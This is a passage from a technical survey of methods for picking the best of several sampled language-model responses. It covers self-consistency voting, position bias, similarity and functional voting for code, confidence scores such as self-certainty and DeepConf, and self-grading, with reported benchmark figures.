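| GSM8K | Universal self-consistency | 87.3% | 85.7% |
| GSM8K | Majority voting | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| CRUXEval | Universal self-consistency | 43.8% | 41.3% |
| CRUXEval | Majority voting | 47.6% | 50.4% |

Additional samples improved the vote but made the model's own choice worse. On GSM8K, universal self-consistency with 64 responses was still ahead of greedy decoding, at 84.0%. On CRUXEval it did worse than taking the first response with a readable answer, which scored 42.9%. For MATH, Kang and colleagues report 54.7% with eight responses and no figure for 64. They left out results where more than a fifth of the prompts were too long for the model. A longer context window would fix the length problem but not necessarily the miscounting.

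### The order of the candidates

Language models often favour options in certain positions on a list. To test for this, Chen and colleagues shuffled the candidates five times. PaLM 2-L's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on MATH, so they concluded that order had little effect.

However, a model can have stable accuracy and still favor a position. A model that always chose the first candidate would also have a stable average, because shuffling puts a random response first each time. Its accuracy would match that of random choice. PaLM 2-L did better than that, so it was responding to content at least some of the time. Detecting a partial preference requires counting how often the model chooses each position.

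Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) made such a count in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*. Llama-3.1-8B chose among five responses by GPT-4o-mini, so one model was judging another's output. The table shows how often Llama chose the response in each position under two instructions. One asked for the most consistent response, and the other, which came with worked examples, asked the model to score the responses and select one.

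| Benchmark | Instruction | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Most consistent | 90.2% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| MATH-500 | Score and select | 51.4% | 2.2% | 8.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Most consistent | 34.2% | 19.1% | 7.2% | 24.0% | 15.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Score and select | 22.1% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 13.5% | 48.3% |

If position had no effect, each column would show about 20%. The 90% on MATH-500 overstates the problem, because when all five responses agree, the first is as good as any other. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, changing the instruction moved the position the model chose most often from first to last. The worked examples alone do not explain this, since the model chose the last position only 19.7% of the time when the consistency prompt also included examples.

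Reordering the candidates shows how much these preferences affect accuracy. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, three orders gave 46.0%, 41.9% and 45.0%, a range of eight questions. The averages over all seven benchmarks were 62.1%, 61.5% and 61.6%, so the effect largely cancelled out. On one benchmark, a set of puzzles about assigning people to teams, 43% of the replies contained no usable choice, which did more harm than the order of the candidates. Anyone worried about order can repeat the request with the candidates shuffled and keep the response that the model chooses most often.

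### "Most consistent" and "best"

Asking for the most consistent response can give a different result from asking for the best one. Suppose four of the five answers about the sky had said that it reflects the sea. A model that followed the instruction to pick the most consistent response would choose one of those four, but if asked for the best response, it could apply the physics of light and choose the fifth. Asking for consistency is meant to reproduce the result of a vote, including its mistakes, while asking for quality relies on the model's ability to grade answers.

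Lee and colleagues compared two ways of asking a model to choose among its own responses. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 48.5% over seven benchmarks when asked for the most consistent response and 46.1% when asked to score the responses and select one, with worked examples in both prompts. The largest difference was on GPQA, at 28.3% against 21.2%. Scoring did slightly better on a set of puzzles about where people would look for objects. This was a single run with one small model, so it is weak evidence about stronger models, which may be much better at grading. A plain vote reached 50.1%, higher than either instruction, and a perfect selector would have reached 71.4%.

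A more specific instruction can also help. When Chen and colleagues asked PaLM 2-L for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, its ROUGE-1 score rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on GovReport and from 31.7 to 33.0 on SummScreen. Length may explain part of the gain, since a longer summary has more chances to share words with the reference. The instruction also includes a person's view of what makes a good summary, which the generic prompt does not.

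In practice, models evidently judge the answers as well as comparing them. Oh and Lee point out that universal self-consistency sometimes gains accuracy by choosing a response that disagrees with the majority. With Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, it chose from the largest group of responses less often than their own method did (86.5% vs. 94.1% of the time), but more of its choices were truthful (50.6% vs. 48.8%).

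Lee and colleagues made their comparison in support of a different approach, ReFeri, which doesn't ask the model to choose a response. It scores each response by how probable the model rates it when given a few worked examples supplied by a person. ReFeri then subtracts a penalty. It replaces the most similar example with the new question and response, and bases the penalty on how much more probable that example's answer becomes. A large increase is meant to indicate that the response copies the style of the examples. With Llama-3.1-8B both generating and scoring the responses, ReFeri averaged 51.3% over three runs, against 48.4% for universal self-consistency and 43.4% for a random choice. ReFeri requires token probabilities as well as the examples.

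### Measuring similarity directly

A program can also look for the majority without asking the model to choose, if it can measure how similar two responses are. Here are invented similarities between the five answers about the sky, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scattering) | – | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 2 (scattering) | 0.7 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
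| 3 (scattering) | 0.8 | 0.6 | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 4 (reflection) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 5 (reflection) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | – | 0.35 |

Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the response with the highest average, in this case answer 1. With $u(y_i, y_j)$ as the similarity of two responses, the rule is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

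The name comes from statistics. The samples stand in for the possible right answers, dissimilarity is the loss, and the rule chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. Majority voting is the special case where $u$ is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. A response whose answer has $v$ votes then scores $(v-1)/(N-1)$, so the most common answer wins.

The result depends heavily on the similarity measure. A cruder measure that counts shared words can favor a minority of answers that repeat a stock phrase over a majority that make the same point in different words. Suppose it gave the three scattering answers only 0.4 with one another but gave the two reflection answers 0.9. With the other entries unchanged, answer 1 would fall to 0.33, answer 4 would rise to 0.43, and the misconception would win.

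Oh and Lee tested a method of this kind that weights shared words by their frequency and probability. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 70.0% on the short-answer benchmarks, which falls between the scores for universal self-consistency and majority voting. They also tried a standard sentence encoder, a small network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. On MATH it reached 43.9%, compared with 39.4% for a single response and 52.5% for majority voting. A general-purpose encoder may produce nearly the same vector for two solutions that share almost every word but have different final numbers.

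Their own method, latent self-consistency, trains the vectors for this purpose. It adds six special tokens to the end of each finished response and averages the model's internal vectors at those positions. Training changes only these tokens, so that responses have similar vectors when their answers match and dissimilar ones when they don't. It doesn't require knowing which answers are right. On GSM8K, the method chose a response from the largest group 99.6% of the time, compared with 86.2% for universal self-consistency, and added less than 1% to the running time. A better way of finding the majority answer can't be expected to be more accurate than the vote itself, and the two were practically the same, at 92.3% for latent self-consistency and 92.2% for the vote.

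The similarity scores also restore a confidence estimate, though a rougher one than vote shares provide. On MATH, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.0 points, compared with 7.6 for vote shares. On the free-form version of TruthfulQA, where voting provides no estimate, the gap was 21.7 points.

Clustering responses by meaning is closer to an actual vote. A program, or the model itself, decides whether each pair of responses has the same meaning, groups those that do, and returns a member of the largest group. With a cut-off of 0.5, the responses in the table above form a group of three and a group of two. The group sizes can serve as vote shares.

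A fixed cut-off may not suit every question, so Oh and Lee estimate the size of the group from the similarities. For each number $K$, they find the response with the highest average similarity to its $K$ nearest neighbours, and they choose the $K$ just before the largest drop in this average. In the example, answer 1 has the highest average for both two neighbours (0.75) and three (0.60). The largest drop comes when the third neighbour is added, so the method uses two neighbours, which makes a group of three, and returns answer 1.

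On TriviaQA, whose answers are often names that people write in several ways, grouping answers by similarity raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 75.7%, from 72.7% with an exact-match vote. It lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 53.2%, from 56.1%. Grouping by similarity can merge different names as well as different spellings of the same name.

The model can also write a new response from the segments on which the samples agree, as in the fine-grained self-consistency that Oh and Lee briefly describe. This suits questions whose answer is a list, because the most widely shared items may be spread over several responses. Chen and colleagues cite work in which combining several lines of reasoning improved answers to medical questions and to questions that need several steps. Merging requires further generation, and the model can introduce new errors while writing the combined text.

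Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, combine several of these signals by training a small ranking model on five features. These cover how often an answer occurs, how close it is in meaning to the other answers, and how well the reasoning behind it agrees. They report higher accuracy than voting on three datasets with the same amount of computation, and the largest gains are on question answering. These gains do not come from the base model alone, because a separately trained ranker counts as an external reward model.

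### Voting on what programs do

Two programs can have no line in common and still do the same thing. Functional majority voting therefore compares their outputs. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, run each of $N$ programs on the same $K$ test inputs and discard any program that crashes, runs out of time or produces output in the wrong format. Each remaining program $c_i$ scores one point for every output it shares with another program on the same input:

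$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(o_{i,k} = o_{j,k})$$

Here $o_{i,k}$ is the output of program $i$ on input $k$, and the program with the highest score is selected. The test inputs come without correct outputs, so running the programs shows where they agree but not which is right. An invented example with three inputs shows how the scoring works.

| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Score |
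|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| B | crashes | – | – | discarded |
| C | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

No two programs agree on all three inputs, so a vote that required identical behaviour would end in a four-way tie. But C, D and E each differ from A on only one input, and each on a different one, so A wins if the vote gives partial credit for each input on which two programs agree.

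On a recent version of LiveCodeBench, with 64 programs per problem, functional voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 30.8% to 41.2%. At least one of the 64 programs was correct on 48.9% of the problems, so functional voting achieved more than half of the possible gain. Launer and colleagues also compared it with semantic voting, which returns the program whose text is most similar, on average, to the others. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, semantic voting raised accuracy from 37.7% to 48.1%. GenCluster, which groups programs by behaviour and then has a model judge the groups against one another, reached 52.7%. Functional voting did better than semantic voting and at least as well as GenCluster, without the additional model calls that GenCluster needs.

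These experiments used the benchmark's own test inputs. A user without such a set has to generate inputs, and if none of them triggers a bug, faulty and correct programs will produce the same outputs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) compares methods that create their own tests. Its method, DiffCodeGen, uses fuzzing, or running programs on many automatically generated inputs. On every model tested, DiffCodeGen outperformed single responses and a method based on agreement between pairs of programs. Its results were similar to or better than those of majority voting on tests that the model itself wrote.

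Better inputs cannot help when most of the programs share the same mistake. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) grouped difficult LiveCodeBench problems by how common the correct behaviour was among Qwen3-8B's programs. Functional voting worked well when the correct behaviour was the most common. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the correct behaviour ranked second, and it could not identify the correct program at third or lower.

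## Scoring answers by the model's own probabilities: self-certainty and its rivals

Voting, clustering and comparing program outputs all judge a response by its agreement with others. Another approach scores each response separately, using the probabilities the model assigned while writing it. This adds almost no computation, can be applied to essays as easily as to arithmetic, and could in principle identify a right answer that only a few samples reached. But it requires access to those probabilities, which providers of the largest commercial models mostly withhold.

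### Four scores and what they favour

Let the response have $n$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_n$, from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Let $p_i(j)$ be the probability the model assigns to token $j$ at step $i$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens.

Total log-probability adds up the logarithms for the tokens the model actually wrote:

$$L(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

This is the logarithm of the response's probability, and like that probability it favours short responses.

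Dividing by the length gives the average log-probability, $L(y)/n$. Many papers instead report perplexity, $\exp(-L(y)/n)$, which gives the same ranking, with lower values being better. A response of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total log-probability of −2.2, while one of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total of −10.5, so the short response has the higher total even though the long one has the higher average. The average can favor repetitive text, which is easy to predict. On the MATH benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that responses that never gave an answer, for instance because the model had started repeating itself, often had low perplexity.

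Entropy uses the whole next-token distribution, including the tokens the model could have chosen but didn't:

$$H(y) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} p_i(j) \log p_i(j)$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is low when one token dominates at each step, so negative entropy serves as the confidence score. At a temperature of 1, the expected log-probability of the next token equals the negative entropy at that step, so the average log-probability is a noisier measure of the same quantity.

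Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues proposed, is the average divergence of the next-token distributions from a uniform one:

$$\text{SC}(y) = -\frac{1}{nV} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V \, p_i(j)\big)$$

Entropy weights each token by its probability, while self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally. This difference comes from the direction of the divergence. The reverse divergence, from the model's distribution to the uniform one, equals $\log V$ minus the entropy, so it would rank responses exactly as entropy does.

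A vocabulary of only four tokens shows how far apart the two scores can be.

| Next-token distribution | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

Self-certainty is higher in the second row, where the model splits its probability almost evenly between two tokens, than in the first, where it puts nearly all of it on one. Each token with a probability of 0.001 adds $-\log(0.004)/4$, or 1.38, to the score, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.80. The score therefore depends heavily on how small the unlikely tokens' probabilities are. In a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, the few plausible candidates at each step have almost no weight in the average.

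A common variant avoids most of this by using only the $k$ most likely tokens, which also makes it easier to obtain from commercial interfaces. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages $-\log p_i(j)$ over those tokens and calls the result token confidence. This can reverse the ranking. With $k = 2$, the first distribution scores 2.32 and the second 0.70. Papers call both versions "self-certainty", although they can differ on which response is more certain.

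### Self-certainty alone and in a weighted vote

Kang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.6. They compared the scores on LiveBench-Math, whose questions came out after the model. They used each score to pick one of the first $N$ responses, leaving out any without a readable answer. Accuracy kept rising up to 64 responses when they selected by self-certainty, but levelled off or declined after 16 with every other measure.

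However, self-certainty did worse than a plain vote on questions with a definite answer. The table gives accuracy with 64 responses per question (32 on LiveBench-Math). "First answer" means the first response with a readable answer, and the last column combines self-certainty with voting. The last row is for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the middle difficulty level of MATH.

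| Benchmark | First answer | Self-certainty alone | Majority vote | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 17.7% | 22.0% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| MATH | 49.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| CRUXEval | 42.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% | 50.9% |
| MATH level 3, reasoning model | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.6% | 88.1% |

Self-certainty alone recovered about half of the vote's gain on MATH. It selects the response with the highest score, so one misleadingly confident response can spoil the result, whereas a vote averages over all 64 responses.

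The rank-weighted vote borrows from the Borda count, an election method in which voters rank the candidates. The responses are put in order of self-certainty, and the response at rank $r$ casts this many votes for its answer:

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

With $p = 0$, every response has one vote, as in majority voting. As $p$ grows, the top-ranked response gains influence until it decides the outcome alone. Suppose five responses, from most to least certain, answer 18, 20, 18, 20 and 20. Majority voting returns 20, by three votes to two. With $p = 1$, the responses get 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so 18 wins by eight to seven. With $p = 0.5$, 20 wins again, by 4.41 to 3.97.

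The best exponent on MATH rose from 0.5 with 8 responses to 1.2 with 64. For general use, Kang and colleagues suggest 0.3 for up to 16 responses and 1.2 for 32 or more, but recommend searching over several values. Too large an exponent lowers accuracy. With 64 responses and $p = 2$, accuracy on MATH fell to 60.0%, below the plain vote.

The ranks matter because the raw scores are hard to combine. Adding up the self-certainty of all responses with the same answer gave 63.5% on MATH, practically the same as counting them. Averaging the self-certainty for each answer gave 46.9% with 8 responses but only 32.9% with 64, far worse than a single response. An average ignores how often an answer occurs, so a stray answer that appears once with a high score can beat one that appears thirty times, and more samples bring more stray answers.

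The gains over a plain vote are small, and Kang and colleagues picked the best exponents on the same questions they used to report the results. On the reasoning model, the 0.4-point advantage is about five questions in a single trial. The case for self-certainty is stronger when a program can't easily compare the outputs. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, it beat greedy decoding with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, and with the Qwen model it also beat universal self-consistency.

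Kang and colleagues also tried replacing the uniform reference distribution with the token frequencies in the model's responses to MATH training questions. Accuracy barely changed on MATH but fell from 88.6% to 86.4% on GSM8K.

### Confidence-weighted voting

Ranks discard the size of the differences between scores. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, keep it by giving a response with score $c_i$ the weight

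$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(c_j / T)}$$

and returning the answer with the largest total weight. Here $T$ controls how much the scores count (it is separate from the sampling temperature). A very large $T$ produces a plain vote, and a $T$ near zero returns the single highest-scoring response. If two responses score 0.90 and 0.85, a $T$ of 0.05 gives the first 2.7 times the weight of the second.

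A good score can greatly reduce the number of responses a vote needs. In an example from Taubenfeld and colleagues, a model chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time, so a plain vote needs 40 responses to reach 90% accuracy. If right responses always had twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than ten would be enough.

Real scores separate the responses less cleanly. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four benchmarks, and tuned $T$ on a tenth of the questions. One of their scores was the length-normalised probability of the response, $\exp(L(y)/n)$. Ten responses weighted in this way were as accurate as a plain vote over 14.6 responses on average. With ten responses for both methods, the weights raised accuracy by 0.8% in relative terms. (The probability that the model assigns to "correct" when asked about its own answer worked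 better, matching a vote over 18.6.)

The same experiments exposed a problem with calibration, the usual way of judging confidence scores. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of responses scored 0.7 are right. If a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, a score of 0.95 for every response to an easy question and 0.05 for every response to a hard one is perfectly calibrated. But it gives all responses to the same question equal weight, so it can't change which answer wins the vote.

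Selection requires a different property, within-question discrimination, which is the probability that a right response scores higher than a wrong response to the same question. Chance is 50%, and length-normalised probability reached 59.0%. Of the scores that Taubenfeld and colleagues tried, the best calibrated was a confidence rating of 0 or 1 stated by the model, but it reached only 52.2% and improved voting the least.

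### Scoring stretches of reasoning and stopping early

An average over thousands of tokens can hide a short passage where the reasoning goes wrong. Deep Think with Confidence, or DeepConf, therefore averages token confidence over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues score each response by its lowest window average, the mean of the lowest tenth of its windows, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens, called tail confidence. They then discard the low-scoring responses and hold a weighted vote among the rest.

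They drew 4,096 responses per question from each model, resampled 512 of them in each of 64 runs, and averaged the results. The table shows some results on recent mathematics competitions. The third column weights each vote by average confidence but keeps all 512 responses. The last keeps only the 10% with the highest tail confidence.

| Model and competition | Majority vote | Weighted, all responses | Weighted, top 10% |
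|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The weights alone changed almost nothing, presumably because average confidence varies too little from one response to the next. Filtering changed the results, but mostly for one model. Across all the benchmarks compared, keeping the top 10% by tail confidence gained DeepSeek-8B an average of 5.5 points and the other two models about half a point each. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions on which the model is confident and wrong. They suggest keeping 90% as the safer option, but this gives up most of the gain. Each competition has only about 30 questions,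 so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts to one question. Averaging over 64 runs reduces the random variation between runs but doesn't add any questions.

A program can also use the lowest window average to abandon a response while the model is still writing it, as the online version does.

1. Generate 16 complete responses and find the confidence threshold that the top 10% of them (or the top 90%, in the cautious version) would pass.
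2. Generate further responses, and stop each one as soon as a window average falls below the threshold.
3. Stop sampling when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 responses.

Since the score is a minimum, it cannot rise as the response grows. A response that drops below the threshold would fail the filter even if it were finished, so stopping it early loses nothing. With the 10% threshold on the four mathematics competitions, this saved between 44% and 85% of the tokens. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024 and fell from 93.3% to 92.4% for Qwen3-32B on BRUMO 2025. But these savings are relative to a fixed vote of 512 responses, and the third step would save tokens even if every vote counted equally.

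### When a confidence score measures length

In tests by Kang and colleagues, most confidence averages were higher for longer responses. Only self-certainty was largely unaffected by length, which they considered one reason for its success. The responses came from Llama-3.1-8B, which writes relatively short solutions. In models that reason at length, a long response often means the model is having difficulty with the problem, and confidence averages can be lower for longer responses.

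Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested DeepConf's lowest-window score on 8,000 responses from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH-500, the score's within-question discrimination was 58.5%, while ranking the responses from shortest to longest reached 71.5%. On GSM8K, the two were about equal, at 62.5% and 63.6%. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, its discrimination fell to 48.6% on MATH-500 and 52.0% on GSM8K, no better than chance.

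One cause is the use of a minimum, because a longer response has more windows and so more chances of a low one. The extra windows matter because confidence drifts slowly over a response, so the window averages still vary. If the confidence values of neighbouring tokens were unrelated, averaging 2,048 of them would cancel nearly all the variation. As a single MATH-500 response grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest window average fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the values within the same responses, which removes the drift, the fall was only 0.15.

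These results come from a single small model, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong responses to compare. Three quarters of the GSM8K responses were shorter than one window, so their scores were plain averages. The results therefore don't show that DeepConf works only through length in Fu and colleagues' much larger models. But ranking responses by length requires no access to probabilities, so a confidence score that does no better is not worth computing. In Mallappa's early-stopping tests, DeepConf's rule also did no better than generating fewer responses with the same total compute.

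Confidence scores may also reflect other features of the text. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a mistake in the first step of an algebra problem lowered self-certainty in the later steps too, which suggests that the score depends on the logic. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this by shuffling the steps of finished responses or scoring each step without the earlier ones. Selection accuracy usually fell only modestly, although the preprint's text and tables differ on the size of the drop. They conclude that the scores mostly reflect local fluency. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation get higher certainty than ordinary words in every model they tested. A solution full of formulas can therefore score higher than an equally good one in prose.

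### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Zhou and colleagues measured how well these scores separate correct from incorrect responses to the same question, and how well they separate questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. The researchers used problems from two mathematics competitions and GPQA's science questions. Self-certainty here is computed over the top twenty tokens, and chance is again 50%.

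| Model | Self-certainty, same question | Self-certainty, between questions | Entropy, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2% | 75.2% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.4% | 75.0% | 50.2% |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 65.5% | 77.5% | 66.6% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 57.3% | 72.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.9% | 66.2% | 51.0% |

Self-certainty clearly beat entropy for three of the five models, which supports the original case for it. But every score was better at separating easy questions from hard ones than right answers from wrong ones. Part of that difference comes from questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because these can count only in the comparison between questions. When Zhou and colleagues excluded them, the difference for self-certainty was no longer statistically clear.

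Tests that pool responses from all questions can hide the weakness. Zhou and colleagues also examined the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth. It ranked the right response first in 80% of pooled pairs, about 99% of which came from different questions, but in only 58% of pairs from the same question. Kang and colleagues use a histogram to show that self-certainty separates right from wrong responses, but it also pools many questions, so some of that separation probably reflects how hard the questions were.

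A simple calculation shows how little a score of this quality can do for a vote. Take a question with only two competing answers and Borda weights with $p = 1$. Let $s$ be the share of responses that are right and $d$ the within-question discrimination. With many samples, the right answer wins if

$$s - \tfrac{1}{2} + s(1-s)(2d - 1) > 0$$

When $d$ is 50%, more than half the responses must be right, as in an ordinary majority vote. At 61.5%, the average for self-certainty in the table, the right answer needs about 44% of the responses. Even with a perfect score it would need 29%, because a rank-weighted vote still counts every response. The weights therefore correct the result only on questions where the right answer would otherwise lose narrowly, and most benchmarks have few of those.

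The end of a response best indicates whether its answer is right. Zhou and colleagues weighted the votes of 256 responses by the rank of each response's logit gap over its last 500 tokens, and average accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.7%. Four of the five models improved. The beginning is more useful for deciding how many responses to draw, since the first 1,000 tokens already indicate whether the question is hard for the model. Sampling until 32 responses had confident beginnings used 82% fewer tokens than always drawing 256. A plain vote over this smaller set was right 78.4% of the time, and weighting the votes raised that to 79.5%.

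Results vary more widely across other models. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight reasoning models on four science and mathematics benchmarks, 20 combinations in all. Self-certainty fell below chance in eight. DeepConf's tail confidence beat self-certainty in 18 but fell below chance in six. Both scores failed on all four benchmarks with Ministral3-14B, where self-certainty averaged 36%. By the formula above, weighting votes with that score would raise the share the right answer needs from 50% to 57%.

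Iwase and colleagues propose a rival score that uses no probabilities. They cut off each response after three quarters of its length, have the model finish it again, and give more weight to answers that reappear. With GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad science questions, right answers reappeared 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. At those rates, a right answer competing with one wrong answer would need only about 25% of the responses to win the weighted vote. The method separated right answers from wrong ones best in 15 of the 20 combinations. Even counting the extra text, it typically matched the best accuracy of a plain vote with less than a quarter of the tokens.

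Other tests of DeepConf had mixed results. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) weights votes by how confidence changes during a response. It reports a gain of 5.4% over majority voting and 1.7% over DeepConf's filtered tail score, so the tail score itself beat majority voting. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), with 128 responses per question, DeepConf-style scores barely changed the result of the vote unless the filter removed 90% of the responses. On web-browsing tasks, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found a success rate of 43.8% for the best version of DeepConf and 43.2% for majority voting.

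### What further training does to the scores

Models trained only to predict text tend to have well-calibrated probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that this extends to whole answers when the models answer immediately. If the probabilities of the different wordings of each answer are added together, answers with a total probability of, say, 70% are right about 70% of the time. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Training a model to follow instructions or letting it reason before it answers can destroy this calibration.

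Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers makes models even more confident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of more than 30 percentage points on mathematics problems in every model before this training. The gap came mostly from overconfidence, which the training made worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests why such training can't correct it. On a set of commonsense questions, the final answer token already had a probability above 0.99 in at least 97.6% of the sampled responses. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own responses more likely, so it had almost no uncertain responses to reinforce. Fine-tuning on worked examples improved accuracy less but left the model much better calibrated.

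Overconfidence does not by itself ruin selection, because a vote compares responses only with others to the same question, and raising every score by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. A more direct test is whether filtering by confidence still improves a vote after training. In *Adapter Thickets* (2026), only the responses with the highest average log-probability could vote, and cross-validation determined how many to keep. This added 0.51 points to a plain vote of 160 responses before reinforcement learning, but only 0.01 points after the full training run. Right responses still had the higher median log-probability in the fully trained model, but its errors had become so alike that there were few dissenting answers for the filter to favor.

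## Asking the model to grade its own answers

Confidence scores are a by-product of writing a response. Alternatively, we can prompt the same model again to judge whether its finished response is right. This takes more computation, but the model can evaluate the whole argument together with its conclusion. Taubenfeld and colleagues found these judgments more useful for weighting votes than the probability of the text.

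### Verdicts, grades and comparisons

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measures how likely a model thinks its own answer is to be true. The model first answers a question. A new prompt then repeats the question, presents the answer as a proposed one, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "(A)". A user without access to token probabilities can ask for the verdict many times and count how often it is "True".

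They tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on tasks that included trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50%, so it was of little use. Adding twenty graded examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, though more with short answers than with programs or worked solutions. Models of every size were better at grading responses from smaller models, so a large model's own responses are among the harder ones for it to judge.

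A numerical grade gives finer distinctions than a yes-or-no verdict, at least in principle. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, asked models to explain their assessment and then give a score from 1 to 10. The most common score was 10 for every model, which leaves many ties at the top of the scale, where the selection happens. (A person can also write down principles for the model to grade against, as in some alignment training.)

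Pairwise comparison needs no rating scale, because the model only has to choose the better of two responses. A knockout tournament among 64 responses takes 63 comparisons, while a round robin, in which every response is compared with every other, takes 2,016. The order of the responses can affect the choice. The models that Song and colleagues tested chose the first response 56% of the time on average. Running each comparison in both orders removes most of this effect but doubles the number of comparisons.

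### When grading raises accuracy

Suppose that a share $p$ of the model's responses to a prompt are right, and that the model, acting as judge, accepts right responses at a rate $a$ and wrong ones at a rate $b$. The share of accepted responses that are right is then

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

This is higher than $p$ only if $a$ is greater than $b$.

If 40 of 100 responses are right, a judge that accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones keeps 32 right and 24 wrong responses, so a random choice among them is right 57% of the time. A judge that accepts 50% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones keeps 20 right and 42 wrong, and accuracy falls to 32%.

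Only the ratio of the two rates matters for accuracy. A stricter judge that accepted 8% of right responses and 4% of wrong ones would also reach 57%, but it would need ten times as many samples to accept the same number. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the inverse of the formula to calculate how many accepted solutions a human expert must read for each valid one. In the example, the expert reads 2.5 solutions per valid one without a judge, 1.75 with the good judge and 3.1 with the bad one.

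Both rates have to be measured on responses to the same prompt. A judge that accepts responses to easy questions more often than responses to hard ones can look accurate across a benchmark, but, as with confidence scores, this doesn't help choose between two responses to the same question.

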